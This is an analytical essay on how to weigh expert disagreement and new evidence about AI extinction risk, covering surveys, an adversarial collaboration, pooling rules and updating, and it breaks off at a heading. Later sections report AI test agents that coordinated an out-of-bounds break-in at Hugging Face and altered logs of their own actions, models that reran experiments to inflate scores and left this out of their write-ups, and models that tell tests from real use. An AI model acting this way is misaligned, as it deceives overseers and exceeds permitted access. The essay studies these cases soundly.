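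A technology can also be so plainly dangerous that experts agree about it. No weapons designer doubts that a hydrogen bomb can destroy a city. Expert disagreement is therefore evidence that AI is neither plainly deadly nor plainly safe. The table is based on made-up starting probabilities and the assumption that experts would disagree 5% of the time about a technology they understood well and 90% of the time about one they didn't.

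| What AI is like | Before learning that experts disagree | After |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood and safe | 40% | 3.9% |
| Well understood and deadly | 5% | 0.5% |
| Poorly understood but safe | 49.5% | 86.1% |
| Poorly understood and deadly | 5.5% | 9.6% |

The probability that experts understand AI poorly rises from 55% to 96%, but the probability that AI is deadly hardly changes, from 10.5% to about 10%. This result depends on the reader's starting probabilities. If the reader had ruled out a plainly deadly AI and moved that 5% to the first row, the probability that AI is deadly would rise from 5.5% to 9.6%.

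The probabilities experts give are usually better evidence of danger than their disagreement. A panel split between 0.001% and 0.01% disagrees tenfold, as does one split between 5% and 50%, but only the second gives much cause for alarm.

### High risk, poor understanding or a bad question

Experts might disagree because they are answering different questions, because nobody understands the technology well, or because the risk is high and some of them refuse to see it. If they are answering different questions, their estimates should converge once everyone uses the same definition and deadline. If understanding is poor, their estimates should shift when they think for longer, and they should struggle to name an observation that would resolve the disagreement. High risk is more plausible if the estimates still differ but even the sceptics' figures are worryingly high.

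*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to show how poor understanding and a loose question can together produce disagreement. One side of the die certainly has a star, three others might have one, and the remaining two do not. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up might answer 1/6, counting only the side they know about. Someone asked whether a star could come up might answer 4/6. Both people know the same things about the die, yet the second answer is four times the first. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, like not knowing what is on the hidden sides, rather than from chance, like the roll. Turning the die over would show what is on those sides, while rolling it again would not, so this kind of disagreement makes further research more valuable.

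### Tools and agents

Experts may disagree partly because some have never studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic researchers, about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety. The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

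These clusters are only tendencies, and they overlap. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, unless many people skipped one of the questions.

The least concerned people in this survey also knew the least about safety concepts. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

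Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, education would narrow the dispute, and much of the disagreement would reflect gaps in experts' reading rather than anything about AI. But some respondents may have learned about the research because they were already worried. About 9% were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship, and their job requires knowing the terms used in this research.

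The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Squared, that means knowledge of the concept accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief. Knowing the term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the phrase, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced systems, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts.

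A small experiment within the survey gave little support to the education theory. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years of study and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

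Sceptics could argue that ignorance of machine learning explains high concern, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the mathematics of ordinary machine learning. Anyone who attributes low concern to ignorance of safety concepts should consider this argument too, though the survey can't establish either explanation.

### Laboratories and universities

Experts also differ according to where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that improves AI. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how close it was. Those at the companies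 mostly saw a clear path of steady improvements, while the academics more often expected obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome.

Both groups had reasons to trust their own view. One researcher with experience at a company said that people there had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be false. Academics had seen decades of grand promises about AI fail. Both groups' memories are accurate, but they don't settle whether the present trend will continue.

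Both groups also work under incentives that would produce these opinions whether or not they were true. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought a university group might lose its funding over such talk. Sceptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers added that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the laboratories, which would widen the gap even if nobody changed their mind.

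If careers and incentives would divide the two groups whether AI was dangerous or safe, the likelihood ratio for this part of the disagreement is close to 1, and it gives a reader little reason to worry more. However, we can't tell from the study how large this part is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get 25 interviews, ten of them through personal networks and recommendations, so they say their results describe the views on each side, not how common those views are.

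### Eight weeks of organised argument

If the experts disagreed because they didn't know the other side's arguments, a long and serious exchange should reduce the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them, and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Critics of the earlier 2022 tournament had complained that its participants barely engaged with one another.

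The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers began their search for this group with names from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They chose participants who disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

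Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population under one million, or the world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes a future where billions of people live under permanent AI control.

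The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
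|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The arguments accounted for little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the concerned group's median forecast was still more than 160 times the sceptics' median.

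Misunderstanding can't easily explain this disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists. A person can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, so some deeper misunderstanding may have remained, but more of the same discussion probably wouldn't have brought agreement. It is common outside AI as well for people to keep their beliefs after working with opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such collaborations reported a clear change in beliefs, though another 41% said it was complicated.

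The definition of the outcome explains some of the gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%. That 32-fold difference is still large, but much smaller than the 160-fold one. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI might kill most people but that killing everyone would be hard.

The groups came closest on a question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to at least one of extinction from AI, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in life satisfaction. This question had both a later deadline and a longer list of disasters, so the totals alone don't show which change brought the groups together. But timing clearly mattered. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental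 work by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. For a claim about 2036, that four-century difference matters far more than the near agreement about the next thousand years.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting. The table shows how two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, expected to react.

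| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe by 2100, initial forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would push these two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A negative one would bring them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts of the finding into a probability of about 22%, which makes the expected gap

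0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

The best crux would thus remove only about one point of the 22.7, or roughly 5%. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising the probability of catastrophe tenfold from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of having to do so.

Evidence could still settle the dispute. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1% can't consistently expect that number to change much, because it has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If they saw more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, that alone would push the average above 0.1%. So a confident person will always report that no single question is likely to change their estimate much, but they may still be badly surprised.

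The question least effective at creating agreement was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6% if that happened, while the median sceptic would not move. Whether superforecasters would become worried mattered most to the sceptics among the questions due by 2030. Both groups were willing to learn from other people changing their minds, but mainly from people who already reasoned as they did.

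Some of the answers were also unstable, which is a sign of poor understanding. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned participants treated two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people as one of the worst possible signs. After about an hour's thought, their median forecast was that such events would make catastrophe less likely. Individual answers to the longer question ranged from 6% to 90%. The organisers warn that no one has shown people can make such conditional forecasts accurately.

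### Who has to prove what

The two groups' different numbers reflected a disagreement about the burden of proof. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within a lifetime, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people could live safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

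Each starting point leads to a different calculation. The sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, which gave a low chance of doom. The concerned group listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive and got a low chance of survival. One participant called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Both can lead to the multiple-stage fallacy, and neither group had a neutral way to choose the default outcome.

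The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics doubted that long theoretical arguments could predict the future and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new and gave more weight to reasoning about what capable systems would do. The concerned group knew that theories have often failed, and the sceptics admitted that no reference class fits AI perfectly, but neither group changed the kind of evidence it relied on.

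Readers can ask both sides to justify their estimates, since choosing a default doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. Someone who says 0.12% should explain why a powerful AI would leave people alive, and someone who says 20% should explain how it would kill them. Even if the sceptics are right, their position isn't wholly reassuring, since several of them said that a 1% chance would be a high risk.

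### Meeting an equally informed dissenter

Philosophers have asked what a person should do when they learn that someone equally capable disagrees with them. Kelly (2006) calls people "epistemic peers" if they are equally intelligent, careful and honest and have seen the same evidence. For example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $38, and the other gets $41. Before they check, neither seems to have a good reason to prefer their own answer.

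Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, concludes that a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own, which he calls the equal weight view. Otherwise, one of two friends adding up many bills could treat every difference as the other's mistake and decide that they were better at arithmetic without ever checking a sum. David Christensen, who also defends moving towards the dissenter's view, told the interview site 3:16 that the main dispute is whether someone may dismiss a disagreement by appealing to the reasoning that the other person disputes. He thinks they may not. A friend who says the other must be wrong because the answer is $38 has only repeated their own calculation.

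Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence about a danger supports a probability of 5%. One person reads it correctly and says 5%, but an equally capable friend makes a mistake and says 45%. If both give the two estimates equal weight, they end up at 25%, even though one estimate rests on a mistake. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, argues that the right response depends on all the evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. On this view, the friend should revise their estimate more than the first person does.

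Kelly seems right about what the evidence supports, but his advice is hard to follow because the person who made the mistake will also feel sure of having reasoned well. Elga's advice is easier to apply and protects people against errors they can't see. In practice, both views lead to much the same first step, which is to go back to the evidence and find the source of the disagreement. The friends can do this by adding up the bill again. The participants in the adversarial collaboration tried to do the same but found that they had no agreed method for estimating the risk.

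Elga argues that the equal weight view would not leave people undecided about every controversial question, as is commonly feared. In the bill case, the friends have a shared record that shows they are equally reliable. In a large controversy, people also disagree about many connected questions, so they may have no neutral grounds for counting each other as peers. The AI dispute closely fits this pattern, because sceptics who think the other side trusts the wrong kind of argument don't regard them as equally reliable on this subject, and the other side takes the same view of the sceptics. But anyone can use this reasoning to stop counting opponents as peers, so a reader should look for a reason that the other side would accept, such as a poor record on similar questions.

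Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, and philosophers disagree about it. Someone who followed it strictly would have to become less confident in it after meeting a capable opponent. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepted that this problem defeats a view that tells people to compromise on everything. He retreated to a partial version, in which people should compromise on many matters but not on how to handle disagreement.

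Experts can disagree without any of them being irrational. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that perfectly rational people can't knowingly keep disagreeing if they started with the same prior probabilities, know each other's current probabilities and know that they are all rational. The people in the AI debate started with different priors. Someone who starts from how slowly most things change and someone who starts from what has happened to less intelligent species can both reason well and still reach very different conclusions.

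### Why a hundred opinions may count as three

A long list of worried experts is weaker evidence than many readers assume if the experts learned their arguments from the same few books or colleagues. Their opinions then add little to those sources, just as ten neighbours who say that a shop has closed add little to the report of the postman who told them all.

Statisticians can calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose n people make errors of similar size, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The average of their opinions is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent opinions:

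n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between errors | What 100 opinions are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

If opinions had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, a million of them would be worth only 3.3 independent ones. A reader would learn much more from a few people who had reached their views separately.

Nobody knows how correlated estimates of AI doom are, but there are signs that the correlation is well above zero. Field and colleagues' interviewees generally said that the people they worked with agreed with them. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration came through a small network of funders and researchers. The sceptics were no more independent, because nearly all of them were superforecasters who habitually started from past frequencies. Beliefs from a shared source may still be true, but a reader should examine the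 source before treating the number of believers as evidence.

Independent evidence can also make a group's combined opinion stronger than that of any member. Suppose five people all start with a 10% probability, and each finds evidence that raises it to 20%. If they all found the same evidence, the combined probability should be 20%. If each found an independent piece, every piece multiplies the odds by 2.25, and together they raise the probability to about 86%. Averaging the five answers gives 20% in both cases, so a reader has to know whether the answers rest on the same evidence before choosing how to combine them.

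### Combining the numbers

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. Suppose five experts, answering exactly the same question, give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15% and the median is 5%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each answer to odds, multiplies them together and takes the fifth root:

(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042

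Odds of 0.042 to 1 equal a probability of about 4%. Someone could therefore report the same five opinions as 15%, 5% or 4%, and all three figures would be correct. Changing one of the experts also affects each rule's result differently.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes one in a million | The 50% expert leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15% | 15% | 6.5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 3% |
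| Geometric mean of odds | 4% | 1% | 1.9% |

The mean makes sense if one of the five experts has the right model of AI and the reader has no idea which. Each expert then has a one in five chance of being right, and the overall probability is the average of their answers. The same reasoning applies when allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong. The average depends heavily on the highest figure, so the reader should have good reason to give the expert behind it the same weight as the others.

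The median is a sensible choice when some answers may be careless, strategic or mistyped, as one of the sceptics' initial forecasts in the adversarial collaboration was. It ignores how extreme the other answers are, which protects it against bad answers but also discards the information in a well-founded extreme view. It also depends on which experts are asked. In the example, adding two more experts who say 0.1% would lower the median from 5% to 1%.

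The geometric mean of odds suits a group of reasonably careful people whose estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred. One expert's move from 0.1% to 1% affects it about as much as a move from 1% to 10%, but barely changes the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose they all consider some new evidence three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. With the geometric mean, the group's figure rises to 11% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, it rises to 27% if they update first and to 35% if they pool first.

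This rule's weakness is that very small answers can dominate it. If one expert answers exactly zero, the result is zero whatever the others say, and seven forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave that answer for extinction from AI. Anyone who uses the rule has to decide how to handle such answers, and that decision may affect the result more than any expert's answer does.

No rule for combining forecasts can correct for a badly chosen panel. Pooling the final medians from the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, gives 10% by the mean and 1.7% by the geometric mean of odds. The two sides have equal weight only because the organisers recruited 11 people for each, so the 10% figure's apparent support for Hubinger depends on that choice. The medians also concern a catastrophe by 2100 that some people might survive, so anyone applying them to his claim would first have to ask how much of the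 risk falls before September 2036.

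## Updating when new evidence arrives

People who start from different probabilities can still follow the same rule when something new happens:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose two readers learn of new evidence that is three times as likely if AI will kill everyone by 2036 as if it won't.

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 10% | 0.4% |
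| Odds before | 1 to 9 | 1 to 249 |
| Odds afterwards | 3 to 9 | 3 to 249 |
| Probability afterwards | 25% | 1.2% |

Both readers have updated correctly, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 9.6 to 23.8 percentage points. Two more independent observations of the same strength would bring the second reader to 9.8%, about where the first began, and the first to 75%.

Nobody can say directly how probable an event in 2026 was if everyone dies in 2036. It is easier to ask how well the event fits each side's picture of AI. Pessimists expect developers to fail to control systems much more capable than people, while sceptics expect people to find and fix the problems as they go. An event that is three times as probable on the pessimist's view has a weaker effect on the probability of extinction, because even that view doesn't make extinction by 2036 certain. Suppose it implies a 30%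 chance and the sceptic's view implies 0.1%. A reader who gives the pessimist a one in three chance of being right has an overall probability of about 10%. The event raises their confidence in the pessimist to 60%, and the overall probability to

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 0.1% ≈ 18%

This is well short of the first reader's 25%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face that lasted several days. They seemed mainly to be looking for clues about how a program would score their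 test.

A pessimist can read this as an early sign of lost control. The agents' instructions ruled out shortcuts, and their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but they joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained successful alterations.

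The break-in also looks like an ordinary security failure, which is how Dinaburg of Trail of Bits described most of the incidents up to September. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks could not be solved in the permitted way, so many agents could pass only by cheating. A shared system let supposedly separate agents find one another. The alterations investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned fooling the automated scorer, not people. Better isolation and solvable tasks might have prevented the whole incident.

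Each reading explains part of what happened. Weak isolation gave the agents an opportunity, but it doesn't explain why more than 90% of those active on the message board during the main attack joined in. One researcher suggested that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That would be less alarming than a general disregard for limits, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate it.

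How much the break-in should change a reader's view depends on which kind of sceptic they had in mind. A sceptic who thought AI would remain a passive tool might have given such an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. If a pessimist would have said 60%, the likelihood ratio is 6. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous behaviour to appear while people can still correct it, so a sceptic of their kind might have said 40%, which makes the ratio only 1.5. These figures are made up, but the break-in does count heavily against the first kind of scepticism and only slightly against the second. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so nobody had put a lasting stop to the habit in the two months before the attack, which is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor too.

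OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, whether similar incidents had occurred and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that METR, which employs two of the three investigators, wants future inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. Those answers would distinguish the two interpretations much better than further detail about the attack. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, for most of their reading, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

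### Gains in mathematics and hacking

AI's results at the Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, had already surprised the 2022 tournament's forecasters. By October 2026, OpenAI's models had also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a research problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

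AI models have also improved quickly at hacking. In April 2026, one became the first to beat a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. By December, two OpenAI models were breaking into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Nobody was defending the network, the developers' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would do against a company with an alert security team.

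These gains are strong evidence against the view that AI would soon stop improving. They give little reason to favour pessimists over sceptics who expected rapid progress all along, or the reverse. Someone who gave such results a 90% chance whether or not AI is deadly has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the results shouldn't change their estimate of the danger.

For other readers, the gains mostly affect estimates of how soon superintelligence will arrive, the first step towards extinction. The middle answers used earlier for Hubinger's claim were a 30% chance of arrival by 2036 and a 5.6% risk if it arrives, for a total of 1.7%. Raising the chance of arrival to 50% brings the total to 2.8%. Hacking ability also affects a later step, because a system that can break into networks has more ways to escape its developers' control, though defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses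 first.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A sudden jump in the speed of AI research would matter more than any single proof, because it could leave people too little time to correct mistakes. The findings from autumn 2026 appear to conflict. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in a November interview, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which also links self-improvement to faster launches. The October figures are better evidence about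 the pace of research than his remark, because a company can release models more often without making each year's improvement larger.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI could do AI research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that it asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. The technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the testers accounted for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it, which suggests that models struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out. But Owen and Bye also call progress exceptionally fast and think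 models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but do less well on open-ended research.

The evidence for acceleration comes mainly from METR's examination of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz, a commentator, considers this several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

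An outsider can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's word for the estimate. METR's record gives them some reason to trust it, because METR has been willing to reject Anthropic's conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey's sample, framing and questions made it very weak evidence about the level of risk.

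The results from Epoch AI and METR can both be right. AI could double a laboratory's pace while failing at whole projects, just as a calculator speeds up an engineer but can't design a bridge. Reading only one of the results would still mislead. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will take over AI research within three years. They think METR's finding is twice as likely if this will happen as if it won't, and Epoch AI's is 0.6 times as likely.

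| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| METR's finding only | 2 | 46% |
| Epoch AI's finding only | 0.6 | 20% |
| Both | 1.2 | 34% |

Better measurement may not arrive soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

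### Alignment results that point both ways

The most hopeful recent result comes from AI systems that did alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, then proposed and tested training methods. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

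In Epoch AI's test, by contrast, the models misled the people they were working for. Both reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. In their private reasoning, both recognised that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

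The difference may be who decides what counts as success. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, and they cite a warning that automated researchers could be dangerous where people must rely on flawed judgement to catch their errors. Aligning a superintelligence probably involves many problems of that kind. The hopeful result is good evidence that developers can remove faults they can measure, but much weaker evidence that they could detect a hidden aim in a system more capable than themselves.

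A reader also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The agents in the Hugging Face attack and the models in Epoch AI's test all tried to raise a score by cheating, perhaps because developers had rewarded high scores in training. Someone who has already updated on the break-in should ask how surprising the inflated results were once they knew about it. If both sides would have expected those results after the break-in, the ratio for them is close to 1, even if it would have been 3 had the results been the only evidence.

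### The judgement of February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a useful baseline because it judged, before these events, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Leading agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, but they had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. The report said that progress through 2030 might slow, continue at the same pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

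Three later developments make that judgement less reassuring. The July agents sustained a joint project for days, newer models broke into a much harder network, and METR found signs of the acceleration that the February report had listed as a possibility. None of this proves the report wrong about the systems of early 2026. The July agents also didn't cause a lasting loss of control. Their activity at Hugging Face dropped sharply once many of their runs had ended, and Wijk and colleagues describe them as seeking better scores, not trying to survive. The February judgement is now out of date, but these developments don't justify the opposite one.

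Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less informative. Suppose a safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 50% of the time. If the initial probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, a pass lowers it to 5.5%. If dangerous models learn to recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.5%.

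Tests of AI systems are getting weaker as the systems become more capable. This sharpens what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma", the problem of having to act before the evidence is complete. The report recommends no particular policy, but waiting for better evidence only helps if it arrives before the harm.

### The charge that nobody can test stories of doom

In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure, which anyone could check by repeating the sums, with p(doom). Nobody can check a p(doom) that way, but people can still test the theory behind it if that theory makes predictions about existing systems.

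*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fails even this easier test. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, by the essay's account, say its work will destroy the world. Barnett and colleagues ask only what the theory predicts about systems that come before an unfriendly superintelligence, and they conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new observation after the fact. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations absent from its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly talk proves little, since developers train models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

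Probability theory supports part of the charge. If bad behaviour is evidence for a theory, good behaviour must be evidence against it, though perhaps much weaker. Suppose a pessimist expects an alarming outburst in 1 conversation in 1,000 and a sceptic expects one in 10,000. One outburst multiplies the odds in the pessimist's favour by 10. A conversation without one multiplies them by 0.9991, which barely changes them, but about 2,560 such conversations cancel the outburst. Yudkowsky and Soares list as evidence an episode in which the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages. If they count that episode, they must also give some weight to the conversations in which nothing of the kind happened.

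A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. Theory can justify a warning. In 1946, physicists used theory to decide whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but that theory concerned rates that others could measure and later did. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about strange aims does not yet include a quantity that others could measure.

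A better reply from pessimists is that the problem affects both sides. If a story of doom and a story of success predict the same events until superintelligence arrives, nothing that happens before then can confirm either one. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but the difficulty is a reason to be suspicious of great confidence on either side.

Barnett and colleagues would answer that the stories do differ beforehand. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity. People could observe and correct failures during that period, as OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The main disagreement is over whether lessons from weaker systems will still hold for one that could win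 a conflict with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares think those lessons may fail at that point, which nobody can test in advance.

Some pessimists do make predictions that can fail. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put dates on their predictions in *AI 2027* and later graded their own accuracy. Barnett and colleagues also made a testable prediction in November 2025, when they wrote that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). The July break-in fits their prediction because it was reward hacking on a huge scale. But it also showed that reward hacking can grow into an organised attack on another company, which makes it look more dangerous than they suggested.

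### Why past false alarms prove little

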